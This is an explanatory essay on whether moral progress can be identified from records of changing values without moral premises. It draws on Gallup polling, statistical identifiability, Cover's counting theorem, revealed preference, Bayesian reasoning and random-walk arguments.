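# Can moral progress be identified from a record of changing values without moral assumptions?

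## What does it mean to ask whether progress can be identified from a record of changing values?

Moral progress is change for the better in what a society values, or in how its members and institutions behave. Historians, pollsters and social scientists document how values have changed, and philosophers argue about what would make one set of values better than another. The question here is whether anyone could infer which changes were improvements from a complete enough record of what people valued and when, without any moral premise.

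The American polling company Gallup has one of the clearest records of changing values. When it first asked Americans about marriage between Black and White people, in 1958, 4% approved. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), approval was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalized such marriages nationwide in *Loving v. Virginia*. Approval reached a majority in 1997, at 64%, and rose to 94% in July 2021, the latest reading listed on Gallup's *Race Relations* trends page.

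A rise of ninety points is too large to be sampling error, so opinion certainly changed. Gallup describes the change as one of the largest transformations of opinion it has ever measured, but does not call it an improvement, as most readers today will. A reader who believes that race should be no bar to marriage sees progress in the series, while a convinced segregationist could accept every percentage and see sixty years of decline. These two readers agree about the data but differ in a moral belief that each held before seeing it.

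Pollsters sometimes ask whether a change is good for society separately from whether people approve of it, and the answers can differ. In Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* (2017), 39% of adults said that more people of different races marrying each other was good for society, 9% said it was bad, and 52% said it made little difference. Gallup had found 87% approval four years earlier. Evidently many people approved of the marriages without thinking that their spread had made the country better. Pew's "good for society" figure had also risen, from 24% in 2010, so judgments about whether a change is good are themselves part of the record of changing values. The 2017 poll shows what people then regarded as better, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

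### From a history to a list of scores

Any formal treatment of the question has to represent the history of values in numbers. A *value state* describes what a society values at one time, usually as a list of scores on several dimensions. A *value trajectory* is the sequence of value states the society passes through.

Surveys are the easiest examples to find of value states and trajectories. Every May, Gallup asks about 1,000 adults whether they consider each of a list of behaviors, now 20 long, morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in 2026, 83% considered birth control morally acceptable, 74% divorce, 62% gay or lesbian relations and 52% the death penalty, with cloning humans and extramarital affairs at the bottom. Those 20 percentages, in a fixed order, make up a value state, and the lists for successive years make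 up a trajectory.

Laws and dated texts take more work than surveys to turn into numbers. A researcher might score a law 1 if it permits a practice and 0 if it forbids it, or count the states that forbid it each year. For texts, human raters or a computer program might mark passages in old newspapers or sermons as approving or disapproving of something, and the researcher would average the marks by decade. Each method relies on a judgment about meaning, which readers may overlook once it has become a number. Even in surveys, the wording determines which dimension the pollster measures. Gallup asked in 1965 whether interracial marriage should be a crime and in 1968 whether people approved of it. The results looked contradictory, but a person can disapprove of a marriage without wanting to prosecute the couple. Combining the two questions into one series would show a change in values that never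 happened.

The choice of dimensions also affects what the record can show. Gallup's 20 behaviors mostly concern sex, marriage, medicine and the ending of life. They don't include torture, lying or indifference to the poor, so a society could become far more or less truthful without changing any of the scores. Some entries are also recent. Gallup added birth control in 2012 and first asked about changing one's gender in 2021.

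### Criteria of progress

A *progress criterion* is a rule for judging which of two value states is morally better. It can be written as a function G that gives each value state a number. A change from state v to state w counts as progress if G(w) is greater than G(v), and as *regress* if G(w) is less than G(v). Neither term has a meaning until someone supplies a G. The philosopher Dale Jamieson discusses a plain definition on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one. That definition also needs a criterion like G to give "better" a meaning.

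The 2026 Gallup figures show how much depends on G. Acceptance of five behaviors fell significantly in a single year:

| Behavior | Morally acceptable, 2025 (%) | Morally acceptable, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Using birth control | 90 | 83 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 67 | 58 |
| Gambling | 63 | 57 |
| Sex between teenagers | 41 | 35 |
| Cloning animals | 34 | 27 |

The headline of Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) describes a change in Americans' moral views as puritanical. James Conley, the Catholic bishop of Lincoln, Nebraska, shared the article and objected to this framing, though he did not dispute the percentages. He saw the figures as an encouraging "trend toward more sound moral reasoning", the news site Zeale (2026) reported.

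Two crude criteria can represent the two attitudes. The permissive criterion is the sum of the five scores, which fell from 295 in 2025 to 260 in 2026, so by that criterion the year was one of regress. The strict criterion is the same sum with a minus sign in front. It rose from −295 to −260, which makes the year one of progress, and nothing in the table favors one sign over the other.

Real people's criteria are more mixed than either of these. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) reports that moral acceptance of executions fell from 71% in 2006 to 52% in 2026. Someone who welcomes wider acceptance of divorce may well welcome that fall too. Their criterion then gives acceptance of divorce a plus sign and acceptance of executions a minus sign, with some weight on each, and neither the signs nor the weights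 come from the poll.

Anyone who chooses the standards for counting a change in values as progress makes a *normative assumption*, a premise about what is better, or about what counts as rational or as learning, that the observations do not supply. "Wider acceptance of birth control is an improvement" is clearly such an assumption. "People who change their minds after long public debate have learned something" sounds like a description, but it is also normative, because calling the change learning ranks the later opinion above the earlier one.

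### What "identifiable" means

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. If a clerk always weighs two parcels together and the scale reads 10 kilograms, the parcels might weigh 3 and 7, or 4 and 6. If the scale is unreliable, a thousand more weighings will pin down the total to the gram, but they won't help with the split, because every split that adds up to 10 predicts the same readings. Hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when each possible observation has the same probability under all of them, and no number of those observations can decide between them.

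More data would narrow the margin of error on the total, but we would know no more about each parcel. This problem therefore differs from having a small sample, where collecting more data reduces the uncertainty.

Assumptions can narrow the possible answers when further weighings cannot. Suppose the clerk knows that each parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms and that neither is empty. Then nine splits remain, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. These splits form the *identified set*, the possibilities compatible with both the data and the stated assumptions. If the clerk also knows that the first parcel is two kilograms heavier than the second, the only possible split is 6 and 4, and this answer is as trustworthy as that added premise.

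A record of changing values is like the scale, and the criterion for progress is like the unknown split. The claim that any such record fits infinitely many criteria needs a formal argument, but the disagreement between the bishop and the headline writer already illustrates the problem. A larger sample would have made the five declines more certain without bringing their verdicts closer together.

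### What changed, what caused it, and whether it was an improvement

Discussions of moral history often conflate three questions that call for different evidence: what changed, what caused the change, and whether it was an improvement. Answering the first requires measurement. Answering the second requires comparisons, evidence about timing, and some theory of how opinions change. Answering the third also requires a criterion for improvement. The philosopher Federico Bina similarly distinguishes moral change, which researchers can describe and explain without evaluating it, from moral progress, which is a positive evaluation of a change. He asks any theory of moral progress to supply both a descriptive account of how shifts occur and a separate, justified standard of what makes them better.

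We can learn a fair amount about causes from records. In the interracial marriage series, for example, Gallup's age breakdown shows that approval cannot have risen only because older, disapproving people died and younger, approving people replaced them. In 2021, 91% of adults aged 50 and over approved. Those people were at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among adults under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 49, and 27% among those aged 50 and over. Since no age group in 1991 came near 91%, a great many people must have changed their minds. The segregationist could also accept this finding about how the change happened.

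The main causal distinction is between random drift and directed change. *Random drift* is change with no favored direction, as in a random walk, where each step is as likely to go up as down. A random walk can end up far from its starting point and look like a trend in hindsight. *Directed change* has a cause that consistently pushes one way, whether or not that way is better. Both honest argument and propaganda can push opinion in one direction for decades.

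Some series make the distinction hard to apply. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 65% in 2026. Most of the decline came from Republicans, whose support fell from 55% to 37% while Democrats' did not move, and it came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programs. That pattern suggests a cause rather than chance, though the timing alone does not prove it. The Gallup editor Megan Brenan told Axios that the wider fall in moral acceptability in 2026 could be a pendulum swinging back toward moderation or "a real beginning of something". More years of data may well show which it is, but they will not show whether the country is getting morally better.

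Gallup has put that last question to the public since 2002, asking whether the state of moral values in the country is getting better or worse. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) gives the full series, in which the share answering "getting worse" has never fallen below 64% and was 80% in May 2026. Over the same two decades, Americans grew more accepting of most behaviors on Gallup's list.

Whether people say moral values are declining depends heavily on who is asked and when. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports that 97% of Republicans saw decline in 2023, 39% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, and 67% in 2026. Among Democrats, 87% saw decline in 2026. Majorities of both parties now say values are getting worse, yet the parties are 55 points apart on whether abortion is morally acceptable. Gallup notes that they probably disagree about what the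 decline means and what caused it. If so, the two groups reached the same conclusion from nearly opposite criteria, and their agreement is not evidence for either set of criteria.

### Beliefs, conduct and institutions

A society can come to hold better beliefs without behaving better, and the reverse also happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry gives the treatment of animals as an example. People in Western societies increasingly accept that animals' interests count, and many find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still eat its products. This is progress if we judge only by beliefs, but very little has changed if we judge only by conduct.

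The law on interracial marriage changed before majority opinion did. The Supreme Court changed the law in 1967, but in 1978 only 36% of Americans approved of such marriages, while 54% disapproved. Gallup first recorded majority approval in 1997. A researcher who tracked the law would therefore date the same moral change thirty years earlier than one who tracked majority opinion.

Conduct changed differently from stated approval of interracial marriage. Axios' *Survey* (2026), reporting on research by Gallup and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, notes that interracial couples made up 3% of married couples in 1980 and 10% in 2015. The original study, the Brookings Institution's *Interracial cooperation in the United States*, found that among adults who were married or in a long-term relationship, about 35% of those under 30 had a partner of another race, compared with 14%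 of those aged 70 or over. These figures do not measure how far people live up to their stated approval, because approving of interracial marriage does not commit anyone to entering one. The share of mixed couples also rises when the population becomes more diverse, even if nobody's values change.

People may tell an interviewer what they think they ought to say, a problem that evidence from conduct doesn't have. The Brookings researchers tried to avoid it by using imaginary job candidates whose race and qualifications varied at random, and found that 85% of respondents showed no racial preference. But these were not real hiring decisions, and the same study found that Americans' workplaces remain more segregated than population shares would predict.

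Some improvements would also not appear in a record of values at all. Bina distinguishes progress in morality itself, which includes norms, sentiments and moral institutions, from change that is merely morally desirable. If economic growth lifts a million people out of poverty, the world may be morally better even though nobody's values have changed.

### Not identifiable is not the same as not real

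Moral progress may have taken place even if a record of changing values cannot identify it, just as each parcel has a weight even though the scale never shows it. Nor would the record's limits show that "progress" is only a name for whatever the winners came to believe. A moral realist, who thinks that some values are better whatever anyone believes, can accept that the record cannot identify progress, and so can someone who thinks there are no such moral facts. They disagree about whether those facts exist, and a finding about what the record can determine doesn't settle that.

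It may still be possible to know whether a change in values was progress, because identifiability depends on the kind of data and the assumptions used. The clerk, for example, could get new data by weighing one parcel alone. Philosophers have long disputed whether ethics has a comparable source of knowledge, separate from the history of opinion. But someone who has good reasons to think that the state should not forbid a marriage on grounds of race is entitled to use that criterion to call the change since 1958 progress, and can use Gallup's figures to measure how much progress there was and when it happened.

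The segregationist's criterion fits those measurements just as well, but this makes the two criteria equal only as summaries of the survey. Argument can still settle whether one of them is cruel or rests on false beliefs about race, even though the percentages cannot.

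## Why does any record of changing values fit infinitely many standards of progress?

In the 2026 Gallup figures, one minus sign turned a year of regress into a year of progress. Longer records leave far more freedom. If a society passes through a series of value states and never returns to an earlier one, an observer can label each step progress or regress in any pattern, even at random, and some progress criterion G will fit all the labels. Infinitely many other criteria will fit them too.

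### Building a criterion to match the labels

Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on be the states in order of date, and let G(v₀) = 0. The value of G at each later state is its value at the previous state, plus 1 if the observer labeled the step progress or minus 1 if they labeled it regress. Since no state occurs twice, each state gets only one value. This procedure leaves G undefined for every state that the society did not pass through, so G can take any values there.

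Gallup's series on approval of interracial marriage includes readings of 4%, 20%, 64% and 94%. Each of the three steps between them can be labeled progress or regress, so there are eight possible labelings. If the steps are labeled progress, regress and progress, the procedure gives 4% approval the value 0, 20% the value 1, 64% the value 0 and 94% the value 1. This criterion ranks a society with 20% approval above one with 64%. Probably nobody has ever held it, but it is a rule for ranking value states, and no figure in the series contradicts it.

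Some of the infinitely many criteria differ only trivially. Doubling every value of G doesn't change the ranking, so G and 2G are the same standard. The differences that matter are in how criteria rank states missing from the record. No reading in the example was 40%, so G could give 40% approval the value −5, 0.5 or 300, which would rank it below, between or above the four observed states. If scores can take any value between 0 and 100, there are infinitely many such unobserved states. Even if Gallup's 20 percentages came only in whole numbers, there would be about 10⁴⁰ possible value states to rank.

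Requiring a criterion to vary smoothly, so that nearly identical societies receive nearly identical scores, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the possible value states are points on a map and G is the height of the ground. The procedure fixes the height at a limited number of points. We can always match those heights by placing a smooth hill or hollow at each point, narrow enough not to affect the others, and then shape the rest of the map smoothly in any way we like.

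### Turning a criterion upside down

If G(w) is greater than G(v), then −G(w) is less than −G(v), so every step that counts as progress by the criterion G counts as regress by −G, and the reverse. If G counts a society's whole history as improvement, −G counts all of it as decline.

The twin needs only one extra symbol to state, so a rule of preferring the simplest criterion would barely distinguish between the two. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about working out what a person wants from what they do.

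Political scientists run into the same reversal when they use judges' votes to estimate the judges' positions. Their models place each judge on a line and give each case a number for how strongly, and in which direction, a judge's position affects the vote. If we reverse the line and the sign of each case's number, the model predicts the same votes. The votes can therefore show that two judges sit at opposite ends of the line, but not which end is the left. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* (Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues, 2005) lists this "reflection invariance" among the difficulties of such models.

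Bafumi et al. addressed this by using information from outside the votes. As *On the Identifiability of the Bafumi et. al. Ideal Point Model* explains, they recorded the party of the president who nominated each judge, with +1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat, and let the judge's expected position depend on that number. This settles the direction only if we assume that Republican nominees tend to sit to the right of Democratic ones. Otherwise we could reverse the sign of that relationship along with everything else.

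Few people would dispute that assumption about American judges. To settle the sign of G in the same way, we would need an equally uncontroversial assumption about which value states are better, and the record of values doesn't contain one.

### Agreement about the past leaves the next step open

Two criteria can agree about every step so far and still disagree about the next one. Let v be the latest state in the record and w a new state that the society has just reached. Take two copies of the same G, identical at every earlier state. In the first copy, set G(w) one point above G(v), and in the second set it one point below. The first copy makes the new step progress and the second makes it regress, although they never differed before. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does, relies on a similar trick.)

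Disagreements of this kind can also arise between ordinary criteria. Two people might both have welcomed every rise in acceptance of divorce up to the 2026 figure of 74%. One thinks wider acceptance is always better. The other thinks people used to judge divorced couples too harshly, but that a society should keep some reluctance about divorce, so the figure should stay roughly where it is. If it reaches 85%, the first will see more progress and the second the start of a moral decline. A list of the past changes each approved of would not have revealed this difference.

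### Weighted sums

If the problem comes from allowing any function as a criterion, including ones that rise and fall wherever the observer needs them to, a natural restriction is to allow only weighted sums. The observer gives each dimension one positive or negative weight, multiplies every score by its weight and adds the results. The permissive and strict criteria for the Gallup table were both weighted sums.

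With a weighted sum, a step counts as progress if the weighted changes in the scores add up to more than zero. The list of changes, called a difference vector, is therefore all we need to know about the step.

Consider an invented society with two scores. Acceptance of divorce goes from 20 to 40 to 50, while acceptance of executions goes from 50 to 40 to 70. The changes are +20 and −10 in the first step, then +10 and +30 in the second. Two steps allow four labelings, and each has a weighting that produces it:

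| First step | Second step | Weight on divorce | Weight on executions | Changes in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Progress | 4 | 1 | +70, +70 |
| Progress | Regress | 2 | −3 | +70, −70 |
| Regress | Progress | −2 | 3 | −70, +70 |
| Regress | Regress | −4 | −1 | −70, −70 |

To find the two weights, the observer chooses how much G should change at each step and solves the two resulting equations. A solution exists because neither list of changes is a multiple of the other.

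Records of moral history usually have many dimensions and few dates. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, represents values by 19 scores for each of nine centuries. Nine centuries make eight steps, and each step can be labeled progress or regress, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible labelings. Suppose that the eight lists of score changes are *linearly independent*, meaning that no list is a sum of multiples of the others. To fit any of the 256 labelings, an observer can use a standard G, a weighted sum of the 19 scores, and require it to change by +1 at each progress step and −1 at each regress step. This gives eight equations in 19 unknown weights. Independence guarantees a solution, and the solutions form a family of 19 − 8 = 11 dimensions.

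So even if we fix the size of every gain and loss, each of the 256 labelings has a family of weightings with at least 11 dimensions that produces it. When only the labels matter, the sizes can vary too, so even more weightings produce each labeling.

With 19 scores, eight lists of changes will be independent unless one is an exact weighted sum of the others, and almost any measurement error would break such a coincidence. They can still be close to dependent. If two centuries brought nearly the same changes, calling one progress and the other regress would take enormous weights on the small differences between them. Most people would dismiss such weights as absurd, perhaps rightly, but that is a judgment about what can matter morally.

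An observer can also rank all the states, not just label neighboring ones. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, the engineer Thomas Cover (1967) considers an art judge who gives each painting several scores and ranks the paintings by a weighted average of them. If the number of scores is at least one less than the number of paintings, and the paintings' scores don't line up in a special way, some choice of weights will produce any given ranking. Nine centuries with 19 scores each easily meet that condition, so an observer could use a weighted sum to put them in any of 362,880 orders of merit, including one with the 14th century first and the 20th last.

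With fewer dimensions, weighted sums exclude some rankings. Cover finds that when four paintings have two scores each, weighted sums can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no weighting can put it first or last. Someone who prizes moderation may well think a middle state of values is best, so allowing only weighted sums would rule out that person's morality before anyone examined the record.

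### When there are more steps than dimensions

Annual surveys soon produce more steps than dimensions, and then no weighted sum of the scores can produce some labelings of the steps. With 20 steps and 19 dimensions, the 20 lists of changes can't be linearly independent, so there are 20 multipliers, not all zero, that make the multiplied lists add up to zero. Barring coincidences, none of the multipliers is zero.

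No weighting can label every step with a positive multiplier as progress and every step with a negative multiplier as regress. Under such a weighting, each step's change in G would have the same sign as its multiplier, so the product of the two would be positive at every step. But the products must add up to zero, because the lists cancel. The same reasoning excludes the opposite labeling, and the other 1,048,574 labelings remain possible.

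Cover published the general count in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out as a question about how many ways a flat boundary can divide a collection of points into two classes. Here the points are the lists of changes, and a weighting divides those that count as progress from those that count as regress. For N steps on d dimensions, the number of possible labelings is

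C(N, d) = 2 × [C₀ + C₁ + … + C₍d−1₎],

where Cₖ is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. The formula assumes that the lists are in *general position*, so that any d or fewer of them are independent.

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) proves the formula by adding one step at a time. Each possible labeling of the existing steps can be extended with at least one label for the new step. Both labels are possible exactly when some weighting that produces the existing labels gives the new step a change of zero, because a slight adjustment of the weights can then make that change positive or negative. Requiring a change of zero removes one dimension from the choice of weights, so C(N, d − 1) labelings can be extended both ways. Therefore C(N + 1, d) equals C(N, d) plus C(N, d − 1), and applying this repeatedly from a single step gives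 the formula.

The proof also shows how often past labels leave the next step open, even for someone who accepts only weighted sums. With 19 dimensions the numbers are as follows:

| Steps so far | Possible labelings | Share of all labelings | Share of possible labelings that leave the next step open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 38 | about 137 billion | 50% | 74% |
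| 100 | about 64 billion billion | about 1 in 20 billion | 22% |

Weighted sums can produce half of all labelings when there are two steps for every dimension. This share falls quickly as the record gets longer, so assuming weighted sums rules out almost all labelings of a long record. The number of labelings that weighted sums can produce still grows, and these labelings always come in opposite pairs, because reversing the sign of every weight reverses every label.

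The last column assumes that all possible labelings are equally likely, which isn't true of real moral judgments. Cover warns that his result applies to randomly assigned classes and ignores any tendency of similar cases to belong to the same class. A thoughtful person labeling a hundred historical changes will probably follow a few themes, and their labels may leave the next step's label undetermined more or less often than random labels would.

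Survey answers tend to move together, which reduces the number of ways an observer can label the steps in a record as progress or decline. If all 19 scores rose and fell in fixed proportion, every step would lie along a single line, and only two labelings would be left, one with each direction as progress. But an observer can make more labelings possible by adding terms to the criterion. For example, an observer who thinks tolerance of dissent matters more in a society where religion is strong could put a weight on the product of those two scores. Cover's count still applies as long as the criterion is a sum of weighted terms. Nineteen scores with their squares and all the products of pairs make 209 terms, so it would take more than 209 steps before some labeling was guaranteed to be impossible.

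### What a return to an earlier state rules out

Every result so far has assumed that the society never returns to an earlier value state. If it does return, the record shows, without moral premises, that at least one step in between was not progress and at least one was not regress. The gains and losses in G between two dates add up to the difference between its initial and final values. When the society returns to its initial state, that difference is zero, but gains alone would add up to more than zero and losses alone to less.

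Prohibition, for example, banned the sale of alcoholic drinks throughout the United States from 1920 to 1933. In a record where 1 means the law permits the trade and 0 means the law forbids it, the country goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. An observer can call either change progress and the other regress, but cannot call both progress. The record doesn't determine which change to call progress.

Suppose we draw a dot for each value state and, for each labeled step, an arrow from the worse state to the better one according to its label. Some G fits the labels exactly when the arrows never form a loop. G must rise along every arrow, so a loop would require a state to have a higher value of G than itself. If there is no loop, some dot has no arrow pointing to it. We can place that dot next in a line, erase it and its arrows from the drawing, and repeat until every dot is in the line. Every arrow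 then points forward along the line, so each state's position can serve as its value of G.

All this assumes that G depends only on the value state. Someone might believe that banning alcohol was right for the America of 1920 and that permitting it was right for the America of 1933, when people had seen what the ban did. Their criterion also depends on the date or the preceding history, so permitting alcohol in 1933 differs from permitting it before 1920, and both changes can be progress. It also matters which values the record includes. If Gallup's 20 percentages all returned to their old values, a criterion that depends partly on honesty could still rank the two dates differently, because honesty is not on Gallup's list.

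Economists use a closely related condition to test whether a shopper is consistent. If the shopper buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper, economists take this as evidence that they prefer the one they bought. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 on Monday, and the shopper buys two apples for $4 when two pears would have cost $2. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two pears for $4 when two apples would have cost $2. If the shopper always bought what they valued most, and always valued having more, they would have to value the two apples above the two pears and the two pears above the two apples.

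The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this theory of the shopper implies only that purchases contain no such cycles, and Hal Varian later gave another proof. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that followed. If a set of purchases contains no cycle, some continuous and strictly increasing scale of value explains it. Without the requirement that more is better, even a cycle would not refute the theory, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought any of them. Similarly, if a criterion gives every value state the same number, no change in history counts as progress or regress, and no record could refute the criterion.

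The comparison with shoppers has a limit, however. Economists can infer from a purchase which basket the shopper preferred, provided they accept that people buy what they prefer. A change in values is evidence about which state is better only if we assume that the society moved toward the better state. If we assume that every change was progress, a return to an earlier state refutes the assumption, just as a cycle in a shopper's choices refutes the economists' theory. Without that assumption, we have to decide for ourselves which states are better.

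### What the record does to beliefs about the right criterion

So far the question has been which criteria fit the record perfectly. A reader might hope that probability would do better, and that a long record could at least make some criteria more likely than others. In Bayesian statistics, people start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the competing hypotheses, and data turn it into a *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

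P(G | data) = P(data | G) × P(G) / P(data).

Suppose the truth about which criterion is correct makes no difference to how values change. Then the likelihood P(data | G) is *flat*, meaning that it is the same for every criterion G. It therefore equals P(data), so the two cancel in Bayes' theorem and the posterior equals the prior.

G here means the correct criterion, if there is one, rather than the one people believe in. People's beliefs strongly affect the record. Legislators who think toleration is good will vote for tolerant laws, and a historian can learn from those laws what the legislators thought. A flat likelihood means only that, given what they believed, whether they were right makes no further difference to the record.

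The result is well known in statistics. Gelman (2014), in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, gives the example of an unknown proportion about which the data contain no information, so the posterior has exactly the same shape as the prior. Such an analysis will still run without errors and produce respectable-looking probabilities. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, uses the phrase "no Bayesian free lunch" for this limitation, which means that for some quantities the posterior just repeats what the analyst put in.

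Data can still change beliefs about a quantity they do not identify, if the prior links that quantity to one they do identify. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) work out when this happens. If a clerk who weighs two parcels together already believes that heavy pairs usually owe their weight to the first parcel, a high reading will raise the clerk's estimate of that parcel's weight. For moral history, the corresponding belief would link what is better to how societies tend to change.

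A numerical example shows how much depends on that link. Someone gives the permissive and strict criteria a probability of 50% each, then looks at ten yearly changes in opinion, eight in the permissive direction and two in the strict direction.

- If they think that the correct criterion has no effect on opinion, both criteria stay at 50%.
- If they think that each year society moves toward what is really better with a probability of 70%, the observed changes are about 161 times as likely if the permissive criterion is correct, and its probability rises to 99.4%.
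- If they are pessimists, who think that society moves toward the better with a probability of only 30%, the same ten changes lower it to 0.6%.

Someone unsure about the link could give the optimistic version a probability of 80% and the pessimistic version 20%. After the ten changes, the permissive criterion would have a probability of just under 80%. Centuries of further movement in the same direction would bring it closer to 80% but never above. Their belief in the optimistic version would stay at exactly 80% throughout, because "society is improving by the permissive criterion" and "society is deteriorating by the strict one" predict the same changes. In this example, the record can make them almost as confident in a criterion as they already were that societies improve, but never more confident.

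Philosophers disagree about whether the likelihood is flat. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* summarizes Gilbert Harman's view that moral facts are irrelevant to explaining our observations and beliefs. On that view, people's psychology and circumstances account for everything in the record. Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) quotes his observation that slavery was ancient and existed throughout the New World, but widespread opposition to it arose in the 18th and 19th centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and English- and French-speaking North America. Sturgeon thought that how bad slavery was could help explain when and where the opposition arose.

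If Sturgeon is right, moral facts affect the record, so P(data | G) is not the same for every G. *Moral Explanations* reads Martin Luther King's remark about the arc of the moral universe as a general claim that societies tend toward just institutions because those institutions are just. Anyone who accepts that claim can learn about justice from the direction of history, but they need a reason to accept it other than the record of changing values. A defender of slavery could cite the same record as evidence that societies tend to turn against good institutions.

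### Why this is not ordinary curve-fitting

The first result, about fitting any set of labels, resembles the familiar problem of choosing a curve. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, yet scientists have still learned how planets move and metals expand. The two cases differ in what happens when new data arrive.

Two curves that fit the same ten temperature readings may predict 15 degrees and 40 degrees for the eleventh, and that reading will rule out at least one of them. Over time, a scientist can discard most of the curves that once fit and keep testing the rest. A progress criterion only rates whatever values people come to hold, without predicting what they will be. Approval of interracial marriage rose from 64% to 94% after 1997, and the new figure fit both a supporter's criterion and a segregationist's. A fall to 30% would also have fit both.

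Adding a prediction to a criterion of progress doesn't make the criterion itself testable. For example, we might claim that G is correct and that values will usually change for the better. A long decline by G would count against this combined claim. But it would count equally against the claim that the reverse criterion, −G, is correct and that values will usually change for the worse, because both claims predict the same changes. The failed prediction therefore wouldn't favor either criterion.

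If the record included labels showing which changes were improvements, finding a standard of progress would be ordinary curve-fitting. Suppose a panel whose moral judgment we trusted labeled a hundred changes as improvements or not. We could fit a criterion to the first 80 verdicts and test it on the last 20. A poor criterion could fail this test, and −G would fail if G did well. But the panel's verdicts are moral judgments that somebody has to add to the record.

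## Can statistics separate random drift from directed change?

A record of changing values has no moral labels, but it may still show whether something kept pushing values in one direction. Values that only wandered at random would also tend to resemble today's values less the further back we looked. That pattern is therefore little evidence of a push, though it makes the direction feel obvious to many people.

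### How a random walk comes to look like progress

Suppose one value starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each of 100 steps, with equal chances. Someone living at step 100, who holds the values of that time, judges earlier periods by their distance from the present. At step t, that distance is the sum of the 100 − t steps still to come. Squaring the sum gives the square of each step, which is 1, plus products of different steps, which average zero because the steps are independent. So the expected squared distance from the endpoint is

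E[(X₁₀₀ − Xₜ)²] = 100 − t.

Its square root gives a typical distance. By the same reasoning, the typical distance from the starting value is √t.

| Step | Typical distance from final value | Typical distance from starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 8.7 | 5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 75 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The gap between past and present closes by 5 units in the first 75 steps and by another 5 in the last 25, so history seems to speed up as it approaches the observer's values. Someone who holds the starting value sees steady loss in the same walk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, described this illusion in 2008. With many independent values instead of one, the ups and downs average out and the approach looks even smoother.

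The illusion depends on using the walk's endpoint as the standard. If we fix a standard before the walk begins, the walk's expected squared distance from it grows by 1 with every step. If a society moved steadily closer to a moral code written at the start, that would therefore be some evidence against a random walk, unless we picked that code from the many written at the time because its side later won.

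Holden Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* answers readers who thought it circular to judge the past by today's standards. By progress he means changes that the reader has good reason to endorse, not just any changes. One commenter responded with a graph of simulated random walks in many dimensions, plotting each walk's distance from its position at step 10,000. The commenter's point was that nobody had shown the causes of changing norms to be systematically good, not that norms change at random. Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed today's society was morally better overall. He called particular changes, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, progress because he endorsed them and wanted more like them.

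That reply avoids the illusion, since endorsing a particular change doesn't depend on how far it is from the present. But Karnofsky's standard comes from his own moral views, so the graph is still a reason not to trust future changes just because past ones seem to have had good results.

### Looking for magnetic values

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines 26 parameters, A to Z, on which a culture's values can range from −1 to +1. For example, one society might value racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and another at −0.3. These values change randomly under his Random Walk Theory, while under his Arc of History Theory they tend, slowly and with setbacks, toward the morally correct ones. He proposes a test that does not measure distance from the present.

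If the correct value of A is +0.8, the arc theory predicts that cultures near +0.8 will stay there or soon return, while cultures at −0.6 will gradually move toward it. Schwitzgebel calls values that attract cultures in this way "magnetic". The random walk theory predicts that no value is hard to leave and that trends are temporary and go in both directions, at least between cultures. To test these predictions, researchers would need to survey moral values in many cultures over centuries or millennia, which he admits would be difficult to do well.

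A commenter objected that a random walk with momentum could imitate an arc. If each step has a 90% chance of repeating the previous step's direction, eight steps in a row will all go the same way with a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Yet the process favors no direction, because the first step can go either way. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this was why comparisons between cultures might work better than the history of one culture. He added that we could allow for momentum if we knew how long it usually lasts.

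Another objection is that, even with better data, a directed change in values might not be moral progress. After a reply from Francois Kammerer, Schwitzgebel added a theory he calls Capitalist Dominance, on which history has a direction, but not a moral one. Another commenter suggested that large cooperating groups outcompete small ones, which would extend people's loyalties from the clan to the nation and beyond. Either process could create magnetic values, whether or not those values were morally better.

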